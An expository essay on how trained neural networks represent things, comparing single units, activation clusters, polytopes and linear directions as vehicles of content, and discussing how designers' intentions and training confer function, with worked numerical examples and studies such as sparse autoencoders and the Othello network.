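# Vehicles of Representation in Artificial Neural Networks and the Role of Designers' Intentions in Fixing Function

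## Vehicles, contents, functions and trained networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into outputs, such as labels or further words, by passing numbers through many simple connected units. Researchers routinely describe these networks as representing things. They might say that an image classifier represents fur, or that a language model represents which language its input text is in. One question this raises is which part or aspect of the network does the representing. Another is what gives that part the function of representing, given that engineers built the network for a purpose but training produced its inner workings. Philosophers have long asked similar questions about brains, and most of the vocabulary for answering them comes from that debate.

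### Vehicle and content

The ink that forms the word "cat" on a printed page has a shape, a colour and a position, and the word means a kind of animal. Philosophers call the ink the vehicle and its meaning the content. More generally, a vehicle is the internal state, part or property of a system that carries a representational content, and the content is the object, property or state of affairs that the vehicle represents. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes that researchers have proposed quite different vehicles in the brain, from single neurons to the activity of whole populations. He adds that one can talk about a vehicle without deciding which content it carries, or whether it carries any.

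Vehicles and contents have different properties. The word "enormous", for example, can be printed in tiny letters. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warned against projecting the properties of one onto the other. The main argument she criticized was that because thoughts have parts that recombine, as sentences do, whatever carries them in the head must have sentence-like parts too. This seemed to her to confuse vehicle with content. She held that whether the vehicles of thought have such parts is an empirical question.

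Machine-learning researchers seldom use the terms "vehicle" and "content". They speak of "features", and Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, showed that they use this word for both. In a 2020 paper on circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a task together), Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which can be true only of something inside the network. But they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are outside the network. In a 2022 paper, Nelson Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, mostly used "feature" for something in the image, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also applied it to curve detectors, which are parts of the model.

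Williams's remedy is to ask separately what a model represents (dogs, or only fluffy-looking things?) and which parts of it do the representing (a single unit, or a pattern across many?). The two questions may need different methods. A thinner use of the word "feature" fits neither question neatly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) defines a feature geometrically, as a subspace of the space used to describe a layer's activity, and leaves whether a given subspace means anything to further evidence. In the older vocabulary, such a subspace is a candidate vehicle.

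### How a network is built and trained

A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Engineers arrange units in layers, with each layer's activations serving as the next layer's inputs. If x is the network's input and aₗ stands for all the activations at layer l, then a₀ = x and aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), where fₗ is the calculation that layer l performs. The last layer's activations are the network's output. When a trained network runs, its weights stay fixed while its activations change with the input.

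A layer's activations at one moment form a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. These points lie in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension for each unit. For example, three units with activations 0.2, 0 and 1.5 give the point (0.2, 0, 1.5) in a three-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a line along which the activations can vary, usually involving many units at once. Moving along the direction (1, 0, 2) raises the first unit's activation by some amount and the third unit's by twice as much.

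The weights begin as random numbers. To improve them, engineers choose a training objective, which measures how far the network's outputs fall short of what the engineers want. An image classifier's objective might penalize a wrong label more heavily when the network assigned it a higher probability. A language model's objective is commonly next-token prediction, in which the error is large when the model assigned a low probability to the word or word fragment that came next.

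Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. For each weight, the training program calculates how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The new weight is w − η(∂E/∂w), where E is the error and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a unit that outputs the sum of its weighted inputs receives 1 and 0.5 through weights of 2 and −1. It outputs 1.5. If the right answer was 1, the squared error is 0.25, and its slope is 1 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. With η at 0.1, the weights become 1.9 and −1.05, the output falls to 1.375, and the squared error drops to about 0.14. Training repeats this over a very large number of examples, adjusting all the weights together. Fine-tuning continues the process from weights that training has already set, usually with a smaller and more specialised set of examples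 or with a new objective, such as people's ratings of the model's answers.

Nothing in this procedure specifies edges, brackets or dogs. Yet *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes how a classifier trained on raw pixels may develop early layers that detect edges and later layers that respond to parts of objects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, recounts how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected individual units in text-processing networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length or open brackets, although nobody had designed them to do so.

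### Probes and interventions

Inspecting units by hand is slow, so researchers now rely mostly on two kinds of tool. One is the probe, a small model trained to detect a property from a network's activations. To build one, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, label each input for the property of interest, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. The probe is often linear, meaning it only takes a weighted sum of the activations. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers using probes between 2016 and 2019 found many properties present in activations, including syntactic categories and sentence length.

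An intervention is a change a researcher makes to a network's internal state to see what difference it makes to the output. The researcher might set some activations to zero, replace them with activations recorded on another input, or shift them along a chosen direction, and then let the rest of the computation run as usual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes this kind of test in its definition of a mechanistic explanation, which must name internal variables and causal pathways that researchers can check by intervening.

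Probing and intervention support different claims, as Joshi and colleagues illustrate with refusal. Suppose a probe predicts from one layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request. This shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is better evidence, but it covers only the conditions tested and does not identify *the* mechanism of refusal. In some cases a probe is highly accurate, yet pushing the activations along the probe's direction does not reliably change what the model does.

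Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, draw finer distinctions. They separate whether an internal state carries information about something, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later processes can use, and whether those processes actually use it. Signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but no linear probe could extract it at that stage. A rat's brain might carry details of the texture of a maze's walls in a usable format even when the rat does not need them. A linear probe therefore provides evidence about what information a state carries and in what format, while an intervention provides evidence about whether later processes use it.

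Much of machine learning uses the most permissive notion on this list, on which any activity that depends on the input represents the input. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The notion is convenient and harmless for many engineering purposes, but it does not allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, who reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. The natural explanation is that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. But if information is measured as statistical dependence, that person's internal states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's. To count the state as mistaken, a theory needs some standard for what the state is supposed to do.

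### What a thing does and what it is for

A function, in the sense used here, is what a thing is supposed to do, so failing to do it counts as malfunction. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. The noise is useful to doctors, but hearts are for pumping, so a heart that stops pumping malfunctions, while one that pumps silently does not. We can describe artifacts in the same way. *Function and Teleology* compares the heart to the windshield wiper, which manufacturers put on cars because it removes water.

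Philosophers disagree about where functions come from, and three kinds recur in the debate. A thing has an intended function if someone designed, deployed or used it for a purpose. For example, a laptop's trackpad is for moving the cursor because its designers intended that, and a grape's seedlessness is for making it easier to eat because growers wanted that. A thing has a selected function, also called an etiological function, if past instances were kept or reproduced because they had a certain effect. Natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped blood, and people kept making plates because plates held food. A causal-role function is the contribution a part makes to a capacity of the whole, regardless of the part's history or anyone's intentions. The heart contributes to the delivery of oxygen, and an engine's pistons contribute to a car's capacity to carry people.

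One object can have functions of several kinds, and they need not match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry describes Beth Preston's example of a plate used to catch water under a potted plant, although generations of plate-makers copied plates for serving food. The same entry reports an example from Dan Sperber in which the kinds overlap. A seedless grape's sweetness still helps the plant spread, because people who like the fruit propagate the vine, even though the grape seems to have lost its biological function along with its seeds.

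Accounts of function also differ on malfunction. On a selection account, a heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers still has the function of circulating enough blood but fails to perform it. On the causal-role account that Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, such a heart lacks that function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* entry explains. Cummins accepted this consequence, but it is more awkward for anyone who hopes to explain misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction.

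### Where the two questions meet

That hope is the starting point of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on the functions of the states or mechanisms involved. Unlike the cruder theory that a state represents whatever causes it, teleosemantics allows for misrepresentation, in which a vehicle represents something as being so when it is not. Suppose a state usually occurs when a dog is in view, and one evening a horse in poor light triggers it. On the cruder theory, the horse is now among the state's causes, so the state means something like "dog, or horse in poor light" and is correct. Every error becomes correct in this way, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If the state instead has the function of occurring when dogs are present, the horse has made it misfire, and it represents a dog as present when none is.

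Teleosemanticists develop the idea in different ways. Fred Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). Ruth Millikan puts more weight on the consumer, the later process that uses a representation. Martínez illustrates the point with tree rings. A forester can read a tree's age from them, but nothing in the tree does, so they represent nothing to the tree. In a network, the later layers are the obvious candidates for consumers.

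If some recent accounts are right, calling something a vehicle already implies that it has a function, before we ask what its content is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a vehicle as the internal symbol, signal or aspect of activity "whose function is to encode content". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation as criteria. Misrepresentation requires a standard of correctness, which a function could provide.

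A function, in turn, must have a bearer. It may be clear that a classifier as a whole has the function of labelling animals, but unclear whether any unit or direction within it has the function of representing fur. Conversely, a researcher who finds a direction that varies with fur has a candidate bearer, but no grounds yet for calling its activity on a picture of a carpet an error. Whatever confers the function must also apply to the proposed bearer. If selection confers it, the bearer must be something selection could keep or discard, and if intentions confer it, they must cover the bearer at least indirectly.

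The functions of hammers and hearts are fairly easy to explain. A toolmaker shapes a hammer's head for striking, and natural selection shaped hearts. Trained networks are harder. People choose the architecture, the data, the objective and the eventual use, but nobody writes the inner parts. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Language models also did not evolve, and Landau and Keren point out that a theory that bases content on evolutionary history alone will have difficulty accounting for them. Some philosophers look instead to the purposes of designers and users, and others to training, which keeps changes to the weights that lower the error. Both approaches face problems. The engineers who wanted correct labels probably never thought about curve detectors. Training acts on weights, while the usual candidates for vehicles are patterns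 of activation, which last only while the network processes an input.

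## Single units and clusters of activation patterns as vehicles

The simplest way to divide a layer into vehicles is unit by unit. On this view, each hidden unit (a unit between the input and output layers) stands for some small property of the input. A pattern of activation across the layer stands for the combination of those properties, each present to the degree its unit is active. The philosopher Nicholas Shea called this the microfeatural assumption in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), and thought researchers often made it tacitly.

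There is a good case for the view that units stand for properties. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that converted written English into speech sounds, most output units stood for a feature of articulation, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, and a pattern across several of them stood for a sound. It is natural to read hidden units the same way. Researchers can check such a reading by looking at what the inputs that most activate a unit have in common. Sometimes the common feature is simple, as with the units for quotation marks and open brackets. The view also fits a fact about memory. Hinton (1986) pointed out that people can recall an item from a partial description, such as an intelligent actor who is also a politician, even if part of the description is wrong. If units stand for properties, the description activates some of the units in the item's pattern, and the connections between units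 can activate the rest.

Shea objected that the contents researchers find in this way are usually complex and often disjunctive. For example, the content of a unit that responds to some vowels and a few unrelated consonants would have to be a list joined by "or". (Units that respond to many unrelated things are also one reason researchers turned to directions.) The contents are also holistic, since adding, removing or reinterpreting one unit changes the content of every pattern in the layer. And two networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights usually end up with different weights, so their units rarely match. The microfeatural assumption then doesn't explain what the two networks have in common, although both succeed at the task.

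He also objected that the assumption would give contents even to the activations of units in an untrained network with random weights, since each unit responds to some odd assortment of inputs. This objection works against the view that responding to something is enough to represent it, but it is weaker against views that also require a function, because nothing has yet given the untrained unit one.

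### Clusters and the conditions they should meet

In his thesis and again in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), Shea set four conditions that vehicles must meet if their contents are to explain how a network works. First, the way of picking out vehicles should abstract from particular weights and activation patterns. Second, it should still capture something about the mechanism by which the network performs its task. Third, other networks trained on that task should be able to have the same vehicles. Fourth, the vehicles should help explain why a trained network often gives correct answers for inputs that were not in its training set. A description of a network can easily meet some of these conditions and fail others. A full list of weights describes the mechanism perfectly, but only for one network. A table of inputs and correct outputs fits every successful network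 but leaves out the mechanism.

He proposed that the vehicles are clusters in activation space. To find them, researchers train the network, freeze its weights, and run the training inputs through it again. They plot each correctly classified input as a point in the hidden layer's activation space, then group points that lie close to each other and far from the rest.

Closeness matters because each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden activations. For two activation patterns a and b, the sums differ by Σwᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), which is small when a and b are close. With weights of 2 and −1, for instance, patterns that differ by 0.1 on each unit give sums that differ by at most 0.3. Shea added, correctly, that only closeness ensures a similar response whatever the weights are. But any actual network has particular weights, and these can make distant points equivalent. A unit with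 weights of 2 and −1 responds identically to (0, 0) and (0.5, 1). Clusters can therefore separate patterns to which the next layer responds identically.

Here is a layer with two hidden units and two examples each of three kinds of input.

| Kind of input | First example (unit 1, unit 2) | Second example (unit 1, unit 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.9) |
| B | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) |
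| C | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.8) |

Unit 1 has activations of 0.9 and 0.8 for both A and B, so nobody could tell A from B by looking at unit 1 alone. Unit 2 alone does not separate A from C either. But the points form three clear clusters. The two examples of each kind are about 0.14 apart, and the closest points of different kinds are about 0.61 apart.

A defender of single units can reply that the two units together separate the kinds. How attractive this reply is depends on what the kinds are. If A is birds, B is bats and C is tortoises, then unit 1 might stand for flying and unit 2 for laying eggs, and birds do both. That description seems at least as good as one in terms of three clusters. If A is kettles, B is violins and C is tortoises, unit 1 stands for "kettle or violin", and the clusters look better. The geometry is the same in both cases, so we also need facts about the inputs to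 choose between units and clusters.

Shea's main argument for clusters concerns new inputs, whose activation patterns often fall into clusters that the training inputs formed. The later layers then process the new inputs in the same way as the training inputs in those clusters. If this keeps producing correct answers, the new inputs presumably share some task-relevant property with the old ones. On Shea's theory, the cluster represents the presented input as having that property. The property must be common to the inputs in the cluster, distinguish them from inputs in other clusters, and be causally or constitutively relevant to whether they have the properties that the outputs represent.

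The engineers need not have had this property in mind. NETtalk was trained to give the right sound for each letter, but its hidden layer separated vowels from consonants. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained networks to predict the next word of a text, and their hidden layers separated nouns from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. The theory also allows for error, because a new input can fall into a cluster without having the property the cluster represents. According to Shea, the outputs get their contents from the modeller's intentions, and the clusters get theirs from their relevance to the outputs. An intention about the outputs therefore helps to fix what a hidden cluster represents, even if the modeller never thought about hidden layers.

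Shea distinguished two versions of the proposal. In the radical version, all the patterns in a cluster count as the same vehicle, much as every voltage below 1.4 volts might count as a 0 in a digital circuit. Similarly, *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* treats physically different states in general as realizers of one vehicle when the mechanisms that operate on them are not sensitive to the difference. In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the patterns at the centres of the clusters, and every other pattern is a combination of these.

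In *Representation in Neural Networks*, Townsend (2023) raises a worry, which he credits to Jon Opie, about the radical version. Networks transform particular activation patterns, never whole regions, so a region seems unable to cause anything. Townsend suggests that we could instead treat every pattern in the cluster as a vehicle with the same content. This keeps most of what Shea wanted, since the cluster still determines which patterns belong together.

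### Comparing different networks

Philosophers had already disputed whether different networks can share contents. In the 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed that nearby points in a network's activation space have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that two people's concepts could be similar in this way only if they occupied similar positions in the same space. Two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings, but the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning.

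Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compared two networks by recording their hidden activations for the same set of inputs, calculating the distance between every pair of points within each network, and correlating one network's distances with the other's. The dimensions of the two activation spaces need not match, or even be equal in number. Rotating or uniformly enlarging one of the spaces does not change the result.

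They tested it on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded measurements of each sample's light at different wavelengths in three ways: as 12 decimals, as 96 binary digits, and as bumps of activity spread over several units. A fourth encoding gave only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units from different starting weights. Networks with the same encoding had hidden-layer correlations above 0.87. The correlations were above 0.8 across the wavelength-based encodings and somewhat lower with the fourth encoding.

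Part of this agreement might come from the inputs, since the decimal and bump encodings correlated almost perfectly before any training. But Townsend reports that in a fuller 2000 version of the study, hidden layers correlated only weakly with the inputs, at about 0.2. That version also varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with at least three, the minimum for doing the task well, had correlations of about 0.9. Townsend repeated the experiments and got similar results.

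Churchland adopted the measure in 1998. He now said that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other contentful points and on its causal relations to the environment, rather than on its position along the axes. Fodor and Lepore objected that an extra hidden unit adds an extra dimension of meaning, so networks of different sizes cannot share contents, just as "wet and drinkable" cannot mean the same as "wet and drinkable and H₂O". They also argued that contents can be similar only if it is possible for contents to be identical.

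Shea replied that the first argument assumes that individual units carry the contents. Without this microfeatural assumption, networks with three and ten hidden units can have the same clusters. He accepted the premise of the second argument, but thought that his theory met it by treating two clusters as having the same content when it assigns them the same property. In his view, distances help to pick out the vehicles and keep their contents distinct, but are not part of those contents. Two networks could therefore share contents even if their clusters were arranged differently, and they would not need a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's measure.

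Townsend's experiments with faces show why this matters. He trained networks to identify people in two sets of photographs, one of ten people and one of fifteen. Among networks with 80 hidden units, the average correlation over all pairs of photographs was 0.94 for one set and 0.88 for the other. When he averaged each person's points to find a centre and compared the distances between centres, the correlations were still high, at 0.81 and 0.82. Networks with between 5 and 25 hidden units also identified people accurately, but while their correlations over all photographs were 0.83 and 0.74, those between centres were only 0.07 for both sets. A likely explanation is that every successful network places photographs of the same person closer together than photographs of different people, which is enough to produce a high overall correlation.

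This result is a bigger problem for Churchland's account than for Shea's. If a face's content depends on its position relative to other faces, the smaller networks have different contents for the same people, even though they do the same job about equally well. On Shea's account, the networks can share contents so long as each has a cluster for each person. The result is also a reason for caution about what similarity scores can establish. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences about mechanisms from such scores could explain some contradictory findings in comparisons of deep networks with primate vision.

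### Polytopes

Clusters depend on where the points happen to fall. Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, proposed instead that the vehicles are polytopes, regions with flat boundaries. The boundaries come from the weights between the hidden layer and the output. In the example with two hidden units, suppose h₁ and h₂ are the activations and there is an output unit for each kind. The unit for A switches on when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.35, the unit for B when h₁ − h₂ is above 0.35, and the unit for C when h₂ − h₁ is above 0.35. Each rule marks off a region, and the rules classify all six examples correctly.

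Azhar takes a region to represent the class of input that contributes most to the mutual information between inputs and regions, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The contribution of class x and region y is p(x,y) log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))], where p(x,y) is the probability that an input belongs to x and lands in y. Suppose there are five inputs from each of two classes, and a region contains all five from class 1 and one from class 2. For that region, class 1 contributes about 0.37 and class 2 about −0.16, so the region represents class 1 and the input from class 2 is an error. This method also rules out contents like "class 1 or a misleading member of class 2", but it requires someone to have divided the inputs into classes beforehand.

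Polytopes have exact boundaries, whereas the edges of a cluster can be vague. Polytopes also include parts of the space that no training input reached. In the two-unit example, a new input at (0.4, 0) lands in the region for B, but it is more than three times as far from the nearest example of B as the two examples of B are from each other. This input clearly falls in the B polytope on Azhar's view, but on Shea's view it is unclear whether it activates the B cluster.

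Azhar's precision has a drawback, though. It is true but not very informative to say that a new input got the right answer because it fell in the region that produces that answer. An explanation in terms of clusters adds that the input resembled earlier ones in a way the hidden layer had already registered. Clusters can also capture intermediate properties, such as being a vowel. NETtalk's vowel cluster contained patterns that led to many different sounds, so it would spread across many regions defined by the outputs.

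Others use "polytope" for smaller regions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) divides activation space along the boundaries set by the units' simple nonlinear functions, such as replacing negative totals with zero. There can be enormous numbers of these regions, and *On polytopes* objects that listing them all is intractable. Azhar's scheme avoids that problem for a network with one hidden layer and a few outputs, since the output units define the regions.

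### Graded quantities and layers without clear clusters

Clusters suit tasks in which inputs fall into kinds, but many properties come in degrees. Imagine a network that estimates temperature, with a hidden unit whose activation rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and an output that is 40 times that activation. Across many inputs, the activations form a continuous line. If we call the whole line one cluster, the vehicle is the same at 5 degrees and at 35. If we cut the line into sections, activations of 0.5 and 0.6 may fall in the same section and count as the same vehicle, even though they produce outputs of 20 and 24 degrees. The next layer responds similarly to nearby points, but the temperature estimate depends on the small differences in its response.

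Shea saw part of this problem. He said that where later processing depends on position within a cluster, the radical version needs a further, lower level of vehicles to capture the differences. The modest version handles the thermometer better, because every point on a straight line is a mixture of the two ends. In *The Polytopal Neural Network*, Mørup (2026) builds something similar into a network by making each layer pass on a mixture of learned "archetypes" whose proportions add up to one. Engineers impose that structure, so it is not evidence that ordinary networks have it. Mixtures also need care when a quantity is circular, like hue. If the hues lie around a ring, an equal mixture of two opposite hues falls in the middle, where there is no hue.

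Even networks that sort inputs into kinds do not always produce neat clusters. Townsend plotted the hidden activations of networks that classified five colours using two or three hidden units. The points tended towards the corners and edges of the space, and neighbouring groups sometimes had little space between them. The space could be divided by colour, but someone who saw only the distances between points might not have found those divisions.

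Shea suggested handling hard cases by looking at how much a small movement from each point changes the next layer's response, and drawing boundaries where the response changes sharply. This sensible refinement brings his clusters closer to Azhar's regions. But he also said that researchers deciding whether to merge or split clusters should prefer divisions that give simple contents. That is in tension with his requirement that we be able to identify vehicles without appealing to their contents. If researchers use the simplicity of the contents to help draw the boundaries, then finding simple contents afterwards is weaker evidence that the boundaries were right.

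Combinations of features pose a different problem for clusters. Wiles and Ollila (1992), in *Intersecting regions*, studied networks that had to bind features in a visual scene, which requires a distinct state for each valid combination. Ten yes-or-no features that can occur in any combination give 1,024 possible scenes. If each scene has its own cluster, each feature corresponds to 512 clusters, and a list of clusters does not show what those 512 have in common.

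Shea allowed that some clusters might be sums of others, and proposed treating only the basic ones as primitive vehicles. Since many sets of components can account for the same points, he added that most components should match clusters that inputs actually occupy. He thought that if a component never occurred on its own, this would usually be due to chance. In scenes, however, it would be normal, because nothing is red without also having a shape and a position.

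## Directions in activation space as vehicles

Such combinations are easier to represent with directions. Suppose each of the ten yes-or-no features has its own direction in activation space, and a layer's activation pattern is the sum of the directions for the features in the scene. Ten directions are then enough to represent all 1,024 scenes, and the patterns for the 512 scenes that contain red all include the direction for red. Directions also suit properties that come in degrees, like temperature, because a pattern can lie nearer or farther along a direction.

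The linear representation hypothesis applies this idea to neural networks in general. If h(x) is a layer's activation pattern for input x, then

h(x) ≈ α₁(x)φ₁ + α₂(x)φ₂ + … + αₘ(x)φₘ

Each φ is a fixed vector (a list of numbers, one per unit) for one concept, and each α is a number that measures how strongly the concept is present in x. The directions stay the same for every input. Strictly, then, the amount of activation along a direction carries the content on a particular occasion, and calling the direction itself the vehicle is shorthand. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature a network uses is represented this way, from a weak version, on which only some are.

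### How a later layer reads a direction

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a small example. In a layer of two units, the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so the pattern for "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5). Both concepts affect both units, so neither unit stands for either concept. But a unit in the next layer with weights of 3 and −1 receives 6.3 from the "dogs" vector and 0 from the "jump" vector, so its total input is 6.3 whenever "dogs" is present, with or without "jump".

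The strongest argument for directions as vehicles is that a later layer can pick one out in a single step, because every unit begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. Nelson Elhage and colleagues made this point in the 2022 paper that popularised the linear representation hypothesis, and added that a layer could not pick out a non-linearly represented feature in one step. This matters for theories that emphasise the consumer of a representation, because an ordinary unit could be that consumer.

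The example has two directions for "dogs", which are easy to confuse. One is the vector that the concept adds to the activations, (2.0, −0.3), which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call its representation vector in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. The other is the vector of weights used to read the concept, (3, −1), which they call its probe vector. A reading is clean if the probe vector is perpendicular to the other concepts' representation vectors, even if those representation vectors are not perpendicular to each other.

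The difference matters for interventions. Suppose another unit reads "jump" with weights of 0.3 and 2. Adding a multiple of (2.0, −0.3) to the activations changes the reading for "dogs" but not the one for "jump", while adding a multiple of (3, −1) changes both. A researcher who pushes activations along an accurate probe's weights may therefore disturb other concepts. The representation vector seems the better candidate for the vehicle, since it is what the concept's presence adds to the activations.

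A single unit could still be a vehicle, because its axis is also a direction. Barez and colleagues explain that these axes have a special status in layers where a non-linear function acts on each unit separately. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The axes have no special status in the residual stream, so there is less reason to expect single units to be vehicles there.

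### More vehicles than units

Elhage and colleagues also proposed that a layer can represent more concepts than it has units, which they called superposition. For example, a layer of two units can represent three concepts, A, B and C, using vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer reads each concept by using that concept's vector as weights and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero.

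| Active concepts | Readings for A, B and C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, B and C each get a reading of −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, so all three readings are right. When A and B are both active, each gets a reading of only 0.5, the same reading A would get if it were active alone at half strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and the layer is in the same state as when none is active. So a layer can have more vehicles than units, provided few of the concepts are active at once. This condition is plausible for language, since any one passage concerns only a tiny fraction of what people write about.

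Garg and colleagues worked out how many units a layer needs for every concept to have an accurate linear reading. If at most k of m concepts are ever active together, about k² log m units are enough, and no arrangement can do much better. So for a fixed k, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of units. Doubling k roughly quadruples the units required, whereas with a non-linear reader it would only roughly double them. A layer might therefore contain a sum of concept vectors that no single later unit could read accurately. The argument from easy reading would not apply to that layer, even though the formula would still hold.

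Superposition would explain why many units respond to several unrelated things. But Barez and colleagues caution that it remains a hypothesis about large language models, and that finding such units does not establish it. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that such units can arise even when there are enough for each concept to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

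If a layer has thousands of concept directions, researchers need a way to find them without listing the concepts in advance. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few directions at a time. Researchers first run the model on a large body of text and record the activations x at one location. An encoder turns each x into a longer list of numbers, f = σ(Wx + b), where σ is a function, such as ReLU, that leaves no negative entries. Each entry is called a latent. A decoder then computes an approximation of x, x̂ = Df + c. Each column of D is a direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant, as the hypothesis requires.

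Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Engineers usually keep the columns of D at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns. Researchers then describe each latent from the texts that activate it most, as they do with units.

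Some latents clearly affect behaviour. Lee and colleagues recount that in 2024 researchers found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and that strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. This is evidence that later layers use the latent's direction. A latent's description alone is much weaker evidence. Joshi and colleagues report that automatically written descriptions can score well even on random structure, which recalls Shea's worry that units in an untrained network also respond to something.

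Engineers must choose the autoencoder's dictionary size, which is the number of latents it has, and their choice affects what they find. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responded to text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, this latent split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text, an effect known as feature splitting.

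In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight sparse autoencoders of different sizes for one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. The layer has 768 dimensions, and the autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. They moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. When they added latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one, latents whose directions were unlike any already there tended to reduce the error, while those with close matches tended to increase it because they duplicated information already in the dictionary.

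The first result implies that the smaller dictionary missed things, so the lack of a latent for a property is poor evidence that the network has no vehicle for it. The presence of a latent is not conclusive evidence of a vehicle either. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might have nine, including one for "blue square". Both can rebuild the activations, but the larger dictionary needs only one active latent per input instead of two, so it incurs a smaller penalty. If later layers respond to blue squares just as one would predict from their responses to blue things and to squares, there is little reason to posit a separate vehicle for blue squares.

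Leask and colleagues looked for canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test whether the directions found by autoencoders can be broken down, they trained further autoencoders on the decoder directions of existing ones. Many directions broke down into combinations of others. A latent for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They concluded that larger dictionaries are unlikely to yield canonical units, and recommended choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. They were unsure whether canonical units exist, which leaves open whether a network has a single correct division into vehicles.

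### The Othello network

Researchers who use probes have to decide beforehand which contents to look for. A network trained on the board game Othello shows how much can depend on that decision. In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

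Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The inputs were only lists of squares, such as "A4", with no board or rules. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To test whether it had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it, about a quarter of the total. That network's predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

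They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The network seemed to represent the board, but not as directions in activation space.

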